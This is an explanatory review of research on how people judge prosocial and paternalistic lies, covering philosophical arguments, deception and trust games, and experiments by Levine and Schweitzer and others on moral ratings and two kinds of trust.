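# How people judge lies told to them for their own good

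## What prosocial and paternalistic lies are, and how reactions to them are measured

A prosocial lie is a lie meant to benefit the person who hears it. Philosophers have argued about such lies for about sixteen centuries, and psychologists and economists now run experiments on them, because they involve a conflict between honesty and kindness, and most people value both. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) gives an everyday example in a chapter written with Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg. Bob has given a poor presentation at work and asks his colleague Joe how it went. Joe thinks it went badly but tells Bob it was very good, because he expects the truth to crush Bob.

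In this literature, a lie is a false statement meant to mislead the recipient, the person the liar speaks to (many papers say "target"). Joe's remark is a lie because he misreports his own opinion, even though nobody can look up whether a talk was good. If he had admired the talk, he would have been mistaken but not lying. If he had truthfully praised only the slides, hoping Bob would take this as praise for the whole talk, he would have misled Bob without lying, which Lupoli calls paltering. Most of the experiments use plainly false statements, so they don't test how people judge the tactful evasions that many of us would use in Joe's place.

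Some philosophers would widen the definition. Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, imagines a boss who thinks his employee should not smoke and refuses him a cigarette break by saying there is no time, when both men know there is plenty. Stokke counts this as a lie although it fools nobody, whereas the psychologists' definition excludes it.

Prosocial lies differ in how they affect the liar. *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) calls a lie altruistic if it leaves the liar worse off, and mutually beneficial if the liar gains as well. Joe's lie is altruistic if his praise leads their manager to pick Bob instead of Joe for the next big client. It is mutually beneficial if it also spares Joe an awkward half-hour. The reverse of an altruistic lie is a selfish truth, a true statement that benefits the speaker and harms the recipient. Joe would be telling a selfish truth if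 he told Bob, accurately, that the talk was dreadful so that Bob would withdraw and leave him the client. Experimenters often compare altruistic lies with selfish truths because people must then choose between an honest person and a generous one.

White lies differ from prosocial lies in that they concern trivial matters and may benefit either the liar or the person being lied to. Someone who denies having taken a colleague's tissue is telling a white lie, but not a prosocial one. A doctor who gives a dying patient an overly hopeful prognosis to comfort them is telling a prosocial lie about a serious matter.

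Researchers disagree about whether the liar's intention or the result makes a lie prosocial. Lupoli uses intention, while the economists Erat and Gneezy, whose games he discusses, use what each party ends up with. Lupoli's reason is that outcomes are hard to know. For example, a woman told that she looks wonderful in an outfit may be happy all afternoon, but then wear it every week and later be ridiculed. Intentions are also hard to know. In a money game, unlike outside the laboratory, the experimenter fixes the payoffs, so intention and outcome normally match unless the experimenter deliberately separates them.

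### How much the liar knows

Joe has not asked whether Bob wants comfort or a blunt account that would help him do better next time, so he is guessing. Lupoli and his co-authors call this kind of lie paternalistic because its benefit depends on the liar's assumption about what is best for the recipient. They contrast it with the unequivocal prosocial lie, which both parties would agree leaves the recipient better off.

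One of their vignettes (short written scenes that participants imagine themselves in) has two versions that differ only in whether the liar knows your wishes. You rehearse a speech in front of a coworker, Nick, who calls it wonderful. The speech goes fine, but weeks later you find out that Nick had not thought it particularly interesting. In one version, you had told Nick in the past that encouragement helps you more than criticism before a speech. In the other, the subject had never come up, and the lie is paternalistic because Nick did not know which you would prefer.

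This kind of knowledge is a matter of degree, so the two labels name the ends of a scale. Lupoli and his co-authors do not claim that any lie is unequivocally good for everyone in every setting. A close friend who has heard Bob discuss criticism for years assumes less than Joe does, and a stranger assumes more. Even the friend assumes something, since a wish Bob expressed last year may not apply to this talk.

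How people judge a lie also depends on what the recipient could do with the truth. Levine, a behavioural scientist at Chicago Booth who worked on both lines of research, also uses the example of a presentation. She says that if you could no longer improve it, learn from it or do anything else with the information, most people would say the lie benefits you. The truth would then cause unnecessary harm, meaning pain from a truth that the recipient cannot use. Joe's lie looks better if Bob will never present again. But if Joe judges on Bob's behalf that the truth is useless, he is again making an assumption.

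Lupoli and his co-authors ran a pilot study with 90 people to see whether people outside psychology draw the same distinction. Each participant recalled a time when somebody had lied to help or protect someone else, then chose between two descriptions of it. Thirty-six per cent said the liar had assumed, without knowing for certain, that lying was in the other person's interests; the rest said the liar had known. One participant described flattery about someone's looks and added that the truth might have served the person better, if it had led to a change in appearance and kinder treatment from others. Participants also thought they had been told both kinds of lie about equally often.

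The pilot shows that people can apply the distinction to cases of their own, but the 36% is a weak estimate of how many kind lies are paternalistic. With 90 people, the sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way. Each participant also picked the example and had to classify it as one type or the other, though the researchers regard the distinction as a matter of degree. The researchers did not ask the people who had heard the lies, and a liar who was confident but mistaken would also report having known for certain.

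### What philosophers have objected to

The oldest arguments are about whether such lies are ever permissible. Augustine, the Christian theologian of the fourth and fifth centuries, thought they were not. Dalrymple (2011), in *Paternalistic over-ride*, recounts a case from one of Augustine's letters in which a man is very ill, his son has died, and the news might harm him. Augustine sympathised with the wish to hide the death but still ruled out the lie. He argued that Scripture forbade it, and that lying for good causes, once permitted, would spread and make it harder for people to trust each other when they talk. Immanuel Kant, in the eighteenth century, also allowed no exceptions. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, quote him as saying that by a lie "a man annihilates his dignity".

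Augustine's worry about trust is a prediction, and experiments can test part of it by checking whether people who discover a well-meant lie stop believing the person who told it. Experiments cannot test Kant's claim or Augustine's appeal to scripture.

Many philosophers reject an absolute ban on lying. Their stock example is a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. If lying to him is permissible, lying to help someone is sometimes permissible. It is less clear whether this covers lying to a person for that same person's good. On the standard account, as Stokke sets it out, paternalism means acting for someone's benefit in a way that interferes with their autonomy, their control over their own life. The murderer can't object to the lie on that ground, since whether to kill somebody else is not a decision about his own life, but Bob can. Stokke cites the philosopher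 Thomas Hill's case of a woman who lies to her roommate to keep the roommate from going back to a former partner. Hill thinks the lie is justified only if the reunion would have been a great disaster.

There is also a dispute over what counts as interference. Stokke describes police officers who tell a widow that her husband died instantly in a car crash, when he died slowly and in pain. The truth would not change any decision she has to make. The officers have not interfered if interference means closing off or steering a choice, but they have if autonomy means governing one's own life more generally, because they have distorted her picture of it. Joe's praise bears on a choice while Bob still has time to rework the talk. After Bob's last performance, he has a complaint only under the broader idea of autonomy.

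"Paternalistic" has two meanings in this literature. Psychologists define it by what the liar knows, while philosophers define it by how the lie affects the recipient's control. A lie can fit one definition but not the other. Suppose Bob has told Joe that he likes encouragement. Joe's lie is then near the unequivocal end of the psychologists' scale, but a philosopher could still ask whether Bob agreed to false praise or only to gentleness. In the pilot study, the 90 participants also read three lies that fitted the psychologists' definition and rated how far each was paternalistic in the philosophers' sense of limiting freedom or autonomy. The average rating was 5.20 on a seven-point scale, well above the midpoint. Lupoli reports no matching ratings for unequivocal lies, so we cannot tell from this result whether people see more interference in a paternalistic lie than in any other.

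In *Lying* (1978), Sissela Bok asked readers to consider lies from the perspective of the deceived. In a passage Stokke quotes, she wrote that people who learn they were lied to about an important matter "see that they were manipulated" and that the lie kept them from choosing on the best information available. Liars are poor judges of how their lies affect the deceived. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of the book, notes Bok's observation that liars do not want to be deceived themselves, and so enjoy the benefits of lying without the risks of being lied to.

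### Who judges the lie, and when

Joe, Bob and a colleague who overhears them may judge the same lie differently. Joe, the liar, knows why he told it. Bob, the recipient, has to guess Joe's motive and goes without the truth. The colleague is an observer, someone who judges a lie told to another person, and has neither gained nor lost by it. A finding about one of these roles may not hold for the others, and much confusion comes from treating observers' approval as recipients' gratitude.

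Some of the evidence on liars comes from diaries, which researchers were already collecting in the 1980s. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) had 77 American students and 70 people from the local community record every lie they told for a week. The students averaged about two lies a day and the community members about one. In each group, roughly a quarter of the lies were meant to protect or help someone else. These figures are now old, and Serota (2010) points out that the samples were small.

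The diaries also support some of Bok's suspicion. For each lie, participants rated how the other person would have felt on hearing the truth, from much better (1) to much worse (9). No one asked the recipients themselves. The average ratings were 5.84 for the students and 5.97 for the community members, slightly on the "worse" side. These averages cover all the lies, including the larger share that people told for their own sake. The students would have told 73% of their lies again, and the community members 82%.

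Most of the recipients could not have answered anyway, because they had not discovered the lies. About a week later, the students said that 59% of their lies were still undiscovered and 23% had been discovered. The community members said 57% and 15%. Both groups were unsure about the rest.

People can judge a lie told to them only once they know it was a lie. If Bob believes Joe's false compliment and a researcher asks what he thinks of Joe, he will be rating a man who complimented him. In experiments on recipients' judgments, participants therefore always find out that the statement was false, and usually also what would have happened if they had been told the truth. As Lupoli notes, people can then ask whether the other person should have lied to them, and sometimes the discovery itself makes a kind lie backfire.

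Such experiments therefore measure reactions to discovered lies, which were the minority in the diaries. They cannot show whether a kind lie that stays hidden leaves its recipient better or worse off. Participants also learn the facts at once, with certainty and from a neutral source, whereas Bob might hear a hint from a third colleague months later and never be sure.

### From ratings to trust

Participants usually either imagine the lie, as in the vignette about Nick, or encounter it in a game where a false message changes how much money they receive. Face-to-face conversations would be more realistic, but when Lupoli surveyed the methods in 2018, he knew of no study that had tracked reactions to a prosocial lie through one.

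The simplest way to measure a reaction is to ask for a rating. In Levine and Schweitzer's 2014 experiments, observers rated a person on seven-point scales, with five items on whether the person and the decision were ethical, moral or good, two on whether the person was kind and well-intentioned, and two on whether the person was honest. Separate scales let a liar score high on kindness and low on honesty, but observers may not distinguish "moral" from "kind". In the first experiment, ethics ratings correlated strongly with kindness ratings (0.77) and only weakly with honesty ratings (0.24). Other studies record behaviour, such as how severely recipients punish the liar when given the chance.

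A recipient who has just gained a dollar from a lie may treat the liar well simply to return the favour. Levine and Schweitzer therefore ran one of their 2015 trust experiments on recipients and a companion experiment on observers, who had no favour to return.

Levine and Schweitzer distinguish two kinds of trust. Benevolence-based trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one believes they mean well. The researchers measure it with the trust game, in which a player can pass money to a partner. The money grows when passed, and the partner may share it or keep it all. They acknowledge that a player's attitude to risk or preference for equal shares may also affect the choice. Integrity-based trust is the willingness to rely on someone's word because one believes they tell the truth. To measure it, the researchers created a game called Rely-or-Verify, in which the decision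 depends on whether the partner's statement is honest. Discovering a single lie could raise one kind of trust and lower the other. For example, after catching Joe in a well-meant lie, Bob might happily leave him in charge of his biggest client during a holiday but ask somebody else how his next presentation went.

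## Money games on whether a helpful liar is ethical

The best-known experiments on whether observers approve of a helpful liar use a deception game. An experimenter pairs a sender with a receiver. The sender learns a fact that the receiver can't see, such as a number between one and five, and sends a message about it that may be true or false. The receiver then makes a choice that determines what both players earn, but only the sender knows the payoffs for each choice. By changing the payoffs, the experimenter can make the same false message selfish, generous or pointless.

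### Where the game came from

The economist Uri Gneezy introduced the game in 2005 to study when people lie, and all the lies in it were selfish. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) describes his design and results. The recipient chose between two ways of dividing some money, A and B, and always earned more under A. The sender could truthfully say that A would earn the recipient more, or falsely say that B would.

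In the first version, a successful lie raised the sender's pay from $5 to $6 and cut the recipient's from $6 to $5, and 36% of senders lied. In the second, the sender still gained $1 but the recipient lost $10, and 17% lied. In the third, the sender gained $10 and the recipient lost $10, and 52% lied. Gneezy then let other senders choose the division themselves, without sending a message. Far more of them took the selfish option (66%, 42% and 91%, respectively), so many people who would take the money would not lie to get it.

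Battigalli and his co-authors use guilt to explain the differences between the three versions. In their model, a sender's satisfaction equals the money earned minus a penalty for guilt. The penalty is the recipient's disappointment (how far the payment falls short of what the recipient expected) multiplied by a number for how prone the sender is to guilt. A sender lies if the extra money outweighs the extra guilt. Gaining one dollar is unlikely to outweigh the guilt of costing someone ten, which fits the 17%. Under this model, a sender has no reason to refuse to tell a lie that makes the recipient richer, since such a lie can only reduce disappointment.

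Gneezy and Sanjiv Erat tested lies of that kind in *White lies* (2012). In the version where both players gain, a die has come up 2 and only the sender knows. Each player gets $20 if the recipient picks 2, and $30 if the recipient picks any other number. Lying seems better for both players, yet 35% of 102 senders told the truth. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people dislike lying whatever its consequences. Vanberg describes and repeats this version of the game in *Who never tells a lie?*.

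Vanberg pointed out that the truth costs the players money only if the recipient believes it. Suppose the recipient follows the message with probability *p*. After a true message, the pair gets the lower payment with probability *p*. After a false one, they get it only if the recipient ignores the message and then happens to pick the number 2 from the remaining five, which has probability (1 − *p*)/5. Telling the truth therefore pays more whenever *p* is below one in six, so a sender who expects not to be believed can use the truth to mislead.

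When Vanberg ran the game again in Heidelberg, 32 of 106 senders (30%) told the truth, close to the original figure. But 24 of those 32 said they expected the recipient to choose a different number, and 19 of the 24 said they had been trying to earn as much as possible. Vanberg estimates that between 6% and 16% of senders avoided the lie because it was a lie. Senders were not paid for accuracy on the questionnaire that collected these answers, so Vanberg also ran two new experiments in which senders had better reason to expect recipients to believe them. In one, both players knew they would always earn the same amount. Neither experiment produced evidence that people refuse to lie when lying helps everyone. Erat and Gneezy's explanation of the original figure therefore looks doubtful.

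*Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (2015) found that people who gave away more money when they could simply divide it were also more willing to tell an altruistic lie. If generous people are more willing to tell such lies, observers have some reason to take the lies as a sign of generosity. Men told more altruistic lies than women, whereas Erat and Gneezy had found the opposite.

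### A kind lie against a selfish truth

Levine and Schweitzer turned the game into a test of how observers judge the sender. Their version, the Number Game, has four steps:

1. The sender learns the number that a random number generator has produced. It is always 4.
2. The sender tells the recipient, "The number picked was", followed by any number from 1 to 5.
3. The recipient, who has no other information, picks a number.
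4. The recipient's pick sets the payments.

In Study 1, if the recipient picked 4, the sender got $2.00 and the recipient got nothing. If the recipient picked any other number, the sender got $1.75 and the recipient got $1.00. A successful lie therefore cost the sender 25 cents and gave the recipient a dollar. The rules also dealt with the problem Vanberg later found in the die game. The sender knew that most recipients pick the number in the message, so a sender who truthfully reported 4 could expect the recipient to end up with nothing.

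The participants who judged the senders learned the rules, passed a comprehension test, and then read what one earlier sender had done. They did not play the game themselves. The 196 people in the final sample came from a city in the north-eastern United States, and their average age was 20. Some read about a sender who had lied and the rest about one who had told the truth. On the seven-point scale for moral character, they rated the altruistic liar 5.03 on average and the selfish truth-teller 4.30. They also thought the liar kinder (5.36 against 3.98) and less honest (3.50 against 5.06).

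The gap in moral ratings is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is substantial for one sentence in a game. Observers rated the honest sender 4.30, slightly above the middle of the scale, so they didn't condemn that sender. They also noticed the lie, since their honesty ratings of the two senders differed by more than a point and a half, but they still thought the liar had the better character.

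The result is easy to overstate. One of the highlights at the top of Levine and Schweitzer's article is "Prosocial liars are perceived to be more moral than honest individuals." *Is Every Lie ‘a Sin’?* (2014), in the business school's magazine Knowledge at Wharton, told readers that many people will judge such deceptions "ethical, moral and even helpful". Neither sentence mentions that the honest person in Study 1 had kept an extra 25 cents and left somebody else with nothing, or that the payoffs gave the sender no way to be both honest and generous.

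### A kind lie against a kind truth

In Study 2, Levine and Schweitzer added a comparison missing from Study 1. Some of the 211 participants read about a sender with the same payoffs as in Study 1. Others read about a sender with the payoffs reversed, so that the truth gave the recipient $1.00 and the sender $1.75, while a successful lie gave the recipient nothing and the sender $2.00. The honest message in this version was a kind truth, a true statement that benefits the recipient but leaves the speaker worse off.

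The four kinds of sender received these average ratings:

| What the sender did | Moral character | Kindness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind truth | about 5.6 | 5.64 | 5.85 |
| Kind lie | 4.80 | 4.97 | 3.91 |
| Selfish truth | 4.31 | 4.21 | 5.18 |
| Selfish lie | about 3.1 | 2.91 | 2.42 |

The two approximate figures follow from other averages in the article. Truth-tellers overall scored 4.98 for moral character, and selfish truth-tellers scored 4.31. Since the groups were roughly equal in size, kind truth-tellers must have averaged about 5.6. The same arithmetic with the liars' overall average of 3.97 gives about 3.1 for selfish liars.

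Observers again rated the kind liar as more moral than the selfish truth-teller, but well below the person who was both kind and honest. With intentions held equal, lying lowered a sender's moral rating from 4.98 to 3.97, while good intentions raised it by more, from 3.71 to 5.21. There was no statistical sign that kindness cancels the penalty for lying. The penalty was about 0.8 points for a kind sender and 1.2 for a selfish one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Observers judged roughly as if they gave separate credit for good intentions and for honesty, with more for good intentions.

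This changes how the headline result applies to ordinary life. In section 1's example, Joe could praise the talk falsely or tell a cruel truth for his own advantage, but he could also tell Bob which parts to fix and offer to help. Study 2 suggests that observers would think better of him for that than for the lie, provided they thought the criticism was as kind as the lie. They might well be harsher on someone who chose a kind lie when a kind truth was also available, but the study doesn't show this because no sender in these games had that choice.

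The evidence for the main contrast is also weaker here than in Study 1. The gap between the kind lie and the selfish truth shrank from 0.73 to 0.49 points, with a p-value of 0.043, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

Study 2 also separated what the sender intended from what happened. Senders knew that a computer would deliver their chosen message only 75% of the time and would otherwise deliver the opposite one. A sender might lie to give the recipient a dollar, but the computer might send the truth instead and leave the recipient with nothing. The outcome made no detectable difference to observers' ratings of the sender.

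That seems generous towards liars whose plans go wrong. Levine and Schweitzer give the example of a colleague who is told that a presentation was great, becomes overconfident and prepares less next time. But the computer caused the failures in their game. Observers may blame a liar who misjudges what a colleague needs, because that mistake is his own. The test may also have missed a small effect, since about a quarter of the participants got at least one of three recall questions wrong, and one of those questions asked which message the recipient had received. The researchers say that removing these people changed none of their findings.

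Participants didn't keep the scales fully separate either. They rated a kind liar as more honest than a selfish liar (3.91 against 2.42), though both had made a false statement about the same number. They also rated a kind truth-teller as more honest than a selfish one. A good deed seems to improve all of a person's ratings, even those it has no bearing on. A factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, put the moral, kindness and honesty questions from Study 2 into one group. This adds to the doubt about whether observers tell "moral" from "kind".

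### Lies that help nobody

In Study 3, Levine and Schweitzer varied who gained from the lie. They recruited online this time, and 269 people completed the study. The truth always gave the sender $2.00 and the recipient nothing. A successful lie could leave both payments unchanged, cost the sender 25 cents, give the recipient a dollar, or do both of the last two. Observers rated the senders' moral character as follows:

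| What lying would do | Sender told the truth | Sender lied |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 4.52 | 3.58 |
| Cost the sender $0.25 and help nobody | 4.75 | 3.68 |
| Give the recipient $1.00 at no cost to the sender | 3.87 | 5.03 |
| Give the recipient $1.00 and cost the sender $0.25 | 3.93 | 4.75 |

When the lie helped nobody, ethics ratings averaged 3.62 for liars and 4.64 for truth-tellers. When it helped the recipient, they averaged 4.88 for liars and 3.90 for truth-tellers. Levine and Schweitzer take the lower rating for liars in the first case as evidence of a direct distaste for lying, since these lies did no harm. This gives some support to the Kantian view that a lie is wrong regardless of its results, but observers abandoned that view when a dollar for the recipient was at stake. Observers of the harmless lies may instead have been reacting to how odd or unreliable someone seems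 when they lie for no reason.

The third row addresses the objection that observers in Study 1 were simply punishing greed. The honest sender in that row gained nothing by being honest, and observers still preferred the liar by more than a point. However, the honest sender had also passed up a chance to give someone a dollar at no cost to herself. Observers could not tell whether she acted from principle or indifference, and they might have rated her higher if she had explained that lying was against her religion.

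The honest senders in all four rows sent the same message and produced the same payments, but their ratings were about 0.7 points lower when a lie would have helped. The researchers' two separate comparisons on this point are statistically borderline (p-values of 0.042 and 0.063).

Observers rated the lie that cost the liar money about the same as the one that didn't, so the approval in Study 1 probably did not depend on self-sacrifice. The liar gave up only a quarter of a dollar, though, and the experiment does not show how people would judge a lie that led to the liar losing a job.

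### What a dollar can stand for

The gaps between ratings of the altruistic lie and the selfish truth were consistent across the three studies, at 0.73, 0.49 and 0.82 points. In all three, the judges were observers, so the ratings don't measure how recipients feel. The stakes were a dollar or two, and the observers knew exactly what the sender was trying to do, which people outside the laboratory often don't.

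Money also makes the benefit unusually easy to judge. Everyone agrees that a dollar is better than nothing, so the helpful lies in these games are close to the unequivocal end of the scale described in section 1. The truth has almost no value to the recipient, who doesn't need to know which number a random number generator produced and could not have used it to make a better choice without also knowing the payoffs. Bob, by contrast, could have used the truth about his talk. These ratings are a poor guide to how people react when they disagree about whether a lie helped at all, as they do with many paternalistic lies.

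The games also cover only a single lie by a stranger. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) describes research on morally motivated lies as still limited because it concentrates on single acts. In 2014, Levine and Schweitzer suggested that someone who habitually tells kind lies might become less credible, and that each further lie might count for less as a sign of kindness. They also suggested that observers might see some prosocial lies as cowardly, which would lower the liar's moral standing, but their rating scales did not include courage.

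### An independent test with feedback instead of money

Cantarero and Białek (2025), in *Selective (dis)honesty*, tested the moral-character result with a different method in preregistered studies. In the first, 296 American participants read about two cooks, Kate and Amy, who had each made a bad dish. Kate takes criticism well and Amy takes it badly. Four people each gave both cooks private feedback. The first told both that their dish was good, and the second told both that it was not. The third lied to Amy and told Kate the truth, and the fourth did the reverse. Each participant rated all four people who gave feedback.

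The researchers had expected the adaptable person to score highest for moral character, followed by the honest critic and then the person who lied to both cooks. The person who lied to both scored highest, at 5.21, though the difference from the adaptable person's 5.06 was too small to be reliable. The honest critic scored 4.77, and the person who lied to Kate and told Amy the truth scored 3.73. The result is more convincing because it went against the researchers' prediction. It also extends the earlier finding to a case where no money changes hands and the honest person gains nothing obvious from telling the truth.

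"Moral" may not mean the same thing in both sets of experiments. Cantarero and Białek averaged four items, which ran from bad to good, immoral to moral, merciless to empathetic, and violent to peaceful. The last two are largely about gentleness, which favours a person who praises bad cooking over one who criticises it. When the researchers ran an unplanned analysis of only the item about how good the behaviour was, the liar's lead disappeared. The honest critic scored 5.00 and the consistent liar 4.91, with no reliable difference.

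Participants rated the harm done by the consistent liar's feedback and the honest critic's almost equally, at 3.72 and 3.62, so a belief that lying had spared the cooks harm does not explain the liar's higher moral score either. This fits Study 2, in which observers gave credit for good intentions whatever the outcome. Although participants gave the liar the higher moral score, they rated the honest critic much more trustworthy, at 5.53 to the liar's 3.70.

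## Money games on whether people trust a helpful liar

Levine and Schweitzer reported in 2015 that people were more willing to hand money to a helpful liar than to someone who told the truth, whereas Cantarero and Białek's participants found the honest critic more trustworthy. These results need not conflict, because handing over money depends mainly on trusting that the other person means well, while "trustworthy" can also mean that a person's word is reliable.

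### How the trust game works

In the first version of the trust game Levine and Schweitzer used, Player 1 had $1 and could keep it or pass it to Player 2. If Player 1 passed it, the $1 became $3, and Player 2 could keep all of it or return $1.50.

Nothing obliges Player 2 to share, and a Player 2 who cared only about money would keep everything. Someone who passes is usually counting on this particular partner to share. The payoffs determine how confident Player 1 has to be. Suppose Player 1 cares only about earnings and thinks the partner will share with probability *r*. Keeping the dollar is worth $1 and passing it is worth $1.50 × *r* on average, so passing is worth more when *r* is above two-thirds. In several later versions, $1 grew only to $2.50 and Player 2 could return $1.25, so *r* had to be above 80%. Because the threshold varies, it makes sense to compare the percentage of people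 who passed only between groups that played the same version.

Participants always played as Player 1. Before deciding, they learned how Player 2 had behaved as the sender in a deception game like those in section 2.

### Handing money to a liar

In Study 1a, the participants themselves received the sender's message, which was either true or a lie. The deception game had the same payoffs as Study 1 in section 2 but used a coin flip instead of a number. A successful lie again cost the sender 25 cents and gave the participant a dollar. Most participants (89%) picked whatever the message said. The researchers then showed them everything the sender had known, so each participant learned whether the sender had lied and what the lie or the truth had been worth to both of them.

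Among participants who had heard an altruistic lie, 56% passed their dollar to the sender, compared with 32% of those who had heard a selfish truth. The experiment had only 121 participants, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percentage points. Participants noticed the lie, rating the liar far more deceptive than the truth-teller (5.37 against 2.88 on a seven-point scale), but they also said they trusted the liar more to return the money (3.77 against 2.72). Trust was limited even in the liar, since both averages were below the midpoint of the scale.

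Some of these participants may have been returning a favour, so Levine and Schweitzer ran Study 1b on observers, who had no favour to return. In a laboratory, 257 people played the trust game with a sender who had either lied or told the truth to somebody else. Participants had also played their own coin game with a different partner, but did not learn the result until the end. This time 39% passed money to the liar and 21% to the truth-teller. The gap shrank from 24 points to 18, but the drop doesn't measure the effect of gratitude, because the payoffs and the type of participant had also changed.

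Study 1a is the only one of these experiments in which the person deciding whether to trust the liar had been told the lie. In the others, the participants were observers. Unlike the observers in section 2, they had their own money at risk, which gave them a reason to judge the liar's character carefully. But because the lie wasn't told to them, they had no personal reason to resent it.

Observers might also have wanted to compensate a liar who had given up 25 cents for someone else. Study 2 tested this on 293 people with lies that cost the liar nothing. In one version, the lie gave the recipient a dollar and left the liar's pay at $2.00. In the other, it benefited both people and raised the liar's pay to $2.25. Participants played the trust game with lottery tickets for a $25 prize so that they couldn't directly compare its stakes with the sums in the coin game. Overall, 63% passed their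 tickets to a liar and 37% to a truth-teller. The share was higher for liars who gained nothing (69%) than for those who gained 25 cents (59%), though the difference could be due to chance.

In the mutually beneficial version, the honest sender had given up 25 cents to tell the truth, so participants could not attribute her honesty to greed. Yet only 36% of them passed her their tickets. She may have looked principled, but participants were deciding whether she would share, and they had seen her tell a truth that cost the recipient a dollar.

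### Separating the lie from the kindness

In all these comparisons, the liar had helped the recipient and the truth-teller had not. For Studies 3a and 3b, Levine and Schweitzer used the reversed payoffs described in section 2, so that some senders could help the recipient by telling the truth and could lie only for their own gain. Study 3a had 312 participants in a laboratory, and Study 3b had 974 online. Study 3b also had control groups, who learned the payoffs but not what the sender had chosen. These are the percentages of participants who passed their money:

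| What the sender had done | Study 3a | Study 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Kind lie | 48% | 71% |
| Kind truth | 47% | 66% |
| Unknown (control groups) | not included | 44% and 49% |
| Selfish truth | 26% | 28% |
| Selfish lie | 24% | 22% |

When senders had the same intentions, whether they had lied made almost no difference to trust, but whether they had been kind made a large difference. In Study 3a, 47% of participants trusted kind senders and 25% trusted selfish ones. In Study 3b, the figures were 69% and 25%, and the control groups averaged 47%, about halfway between, so participants both rewarded kindness and punished selfishness. Levine and Schweitzer therefore conclude that selfishness, not deception, lowers the kind of trust the game measures. On this reading, the honest sender in Study 1 lost trust because she had kept the money, and she would probably have lost as much by lying to keep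 it.

The subtitle of the 2015 article, "When deception breeds trust", is stronger than these results support. A kind lie raised trust compared with a selfish truth or with no information, but a kind truth raised it about as much.

Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there is none. With about 165 people in each of the two kind groups in Study 3b, the sampling error on the five-point gap between them is about ten points either way. The data are therefore consistent with a kind lie lowering trust in the liar by up to about five points or raising it by up to about fifteen. A large loss of trust looks unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

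Participants' ratings showed signs of a small penalty for lying. In Study 3a, self-reported trust averaged 3.05 for liars and 3.46 for truth-tellers, a statistically significant difference. Participants rated whether they trusted their partner to return the money, so the penalty wasn't limited to whether they believed what the liar said. They also rated liars as less benevolent (3.89 against 4.36). A seven-point scale can detect a doubt too weak to change a yes-or-no decision about two dollars.

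The larger Study 3b did not replicate this finding for kind senders, whose trust ratings averaged 4.68 after a lie and 4.71 after the truth. But participants trusted selfish senders less after a lie (1.73) than after the truth (2.18). Levine and Schweitzer suggest that people see honesty as the default, so a lie told for gain looks more deliberately hostile than a truth with the same result.

The researchers also analyzed statistically why kind senders earned more trust in Study 3a. Ratings of the sender's benevolence accounted for the effect, while ratings of deception did not. This fits the researchers' explanation, but participants rated the sender after deciding about the money, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their decision.

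### A game about taking someone's word

Lending someone money doesn't require believing anything they say, so Levine and Schweitzer measured integrity-based trust with a game called Rely-or-Verify. They compare it to an employer's choice between trusting an applicant's account of past jobs and paying to check it.

A participant has to report whether the amount of money in a jar of coins is odd or even, and earns $1.50 for the right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The sender knows the amount and sends a message, "odd" or "even", which may be false. The participant can rely on the message or spend 50 cents to learn the truth. The four possible results are:

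| | Participant relies | Participant verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Message is accurate | Sender $0.75, participant $1.50 | Sender $0.50, participant $1.00 |
| Message is inaccurate | Sender $1.50, participant $0 | Sender $0, participant $1.00 |

The sender gains most from a lie the participant believes and loses most from one the participant checks. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If senders always told the truth, participants would always rely on them. Senders would then do better by lying, participants would start to verify, and senders would go back to the truth. The game has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing.

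Let *p* be the probability that the message is accurate. A participant who relies earns 1.50 × *p* on average, and one who verifies always earns 1.00. The two are equal when

1.50*p* = 1.00, so *p* = 2/3.

Let *q* be the probability that the participant relies. An accurate message earns the sender 0.75*q* + 0.50(1 − *q*), and an inaccurate one earns 1.50*q*. The two are equal when

0.50 + 0.25*q* = 1.50*q*, so *q* = 0.50/1.25 = 2/5.

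In equilibrium, the sender is accurate two-thirds of the time and the participant relies 40% of the time. The article's main text gives the sender's probability of accuracy as 1/3, but that is the probability of an inaccurate message, and Appendix B correctly derives 2/3. If only a third of messages were accurate, relying would earn 50 cents on average and verifying a guaranteed dollar, so no participant who wanted to earn more would rely. The error does not affect the 40% figure, which Levine and Schweitzer use as a benchmark.

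That benchmark describes play between two perfectly rational, risk-neutral people. The two-thirds threshold is more useful for deciding how to treat a sender with a known record. A participant who wants to maximise average earnings should rely on the sender whenever the chance that the sender is truthful seems higher than that.

In a pilot study, nearly 200 people played the game with a sender they knew nothing about, and 31% relied on the sender's message. Their choices correlated with how much integrity they saw in the sender (0.52) and almost as strongly with how much benevolence they saw (0.48). The game therefore tests more than belief in the sender's honesty, because sending an accurate message is also kind: it always leaves the participant at least as well off.

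### One record and two kinds of trust

Study 4 tested Levine and Schweitzer's earlier suggestion that habitual kind lying makes a person less credible. It used two senders, each of whom had played the coin game once with each of four people. One sender had lied every time, always to the recipient's benefit. Two of those lies had cost the sender money, and two had benefited both players. The other sender had told the truth every time, including twice when the truth made both players poorer.

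The payoffs were well chosen because, if the recipients believed every message, the sender earned $5.75 over the four rounds whether by lying or by telling the truth. The liar's four recipients earned $4.00 in total, and the truth-teller's earned $1.00. Unlike the honest choice in Study 1, the honest record as a whole therefore did not look greedy, though it still left other people worse off.

Participants learned about one of the two senders and then played one of the two games with that person:

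| Sender's record | Passed money in the trust game | Relied on the message in Rely-or-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Four prosocial lies | 57% | 37% |
| Four truths | 40% | 57% |

The same four lies made participants more willing to give the sender money in the trust game but less willing to rely on the sender's word in Rely-or-Verify. Participants also reported trusting the liar more than the truth-teller in the trust game (4.11 against 3.54) and less in Rely-or-Verify (3.57 against 4.46).

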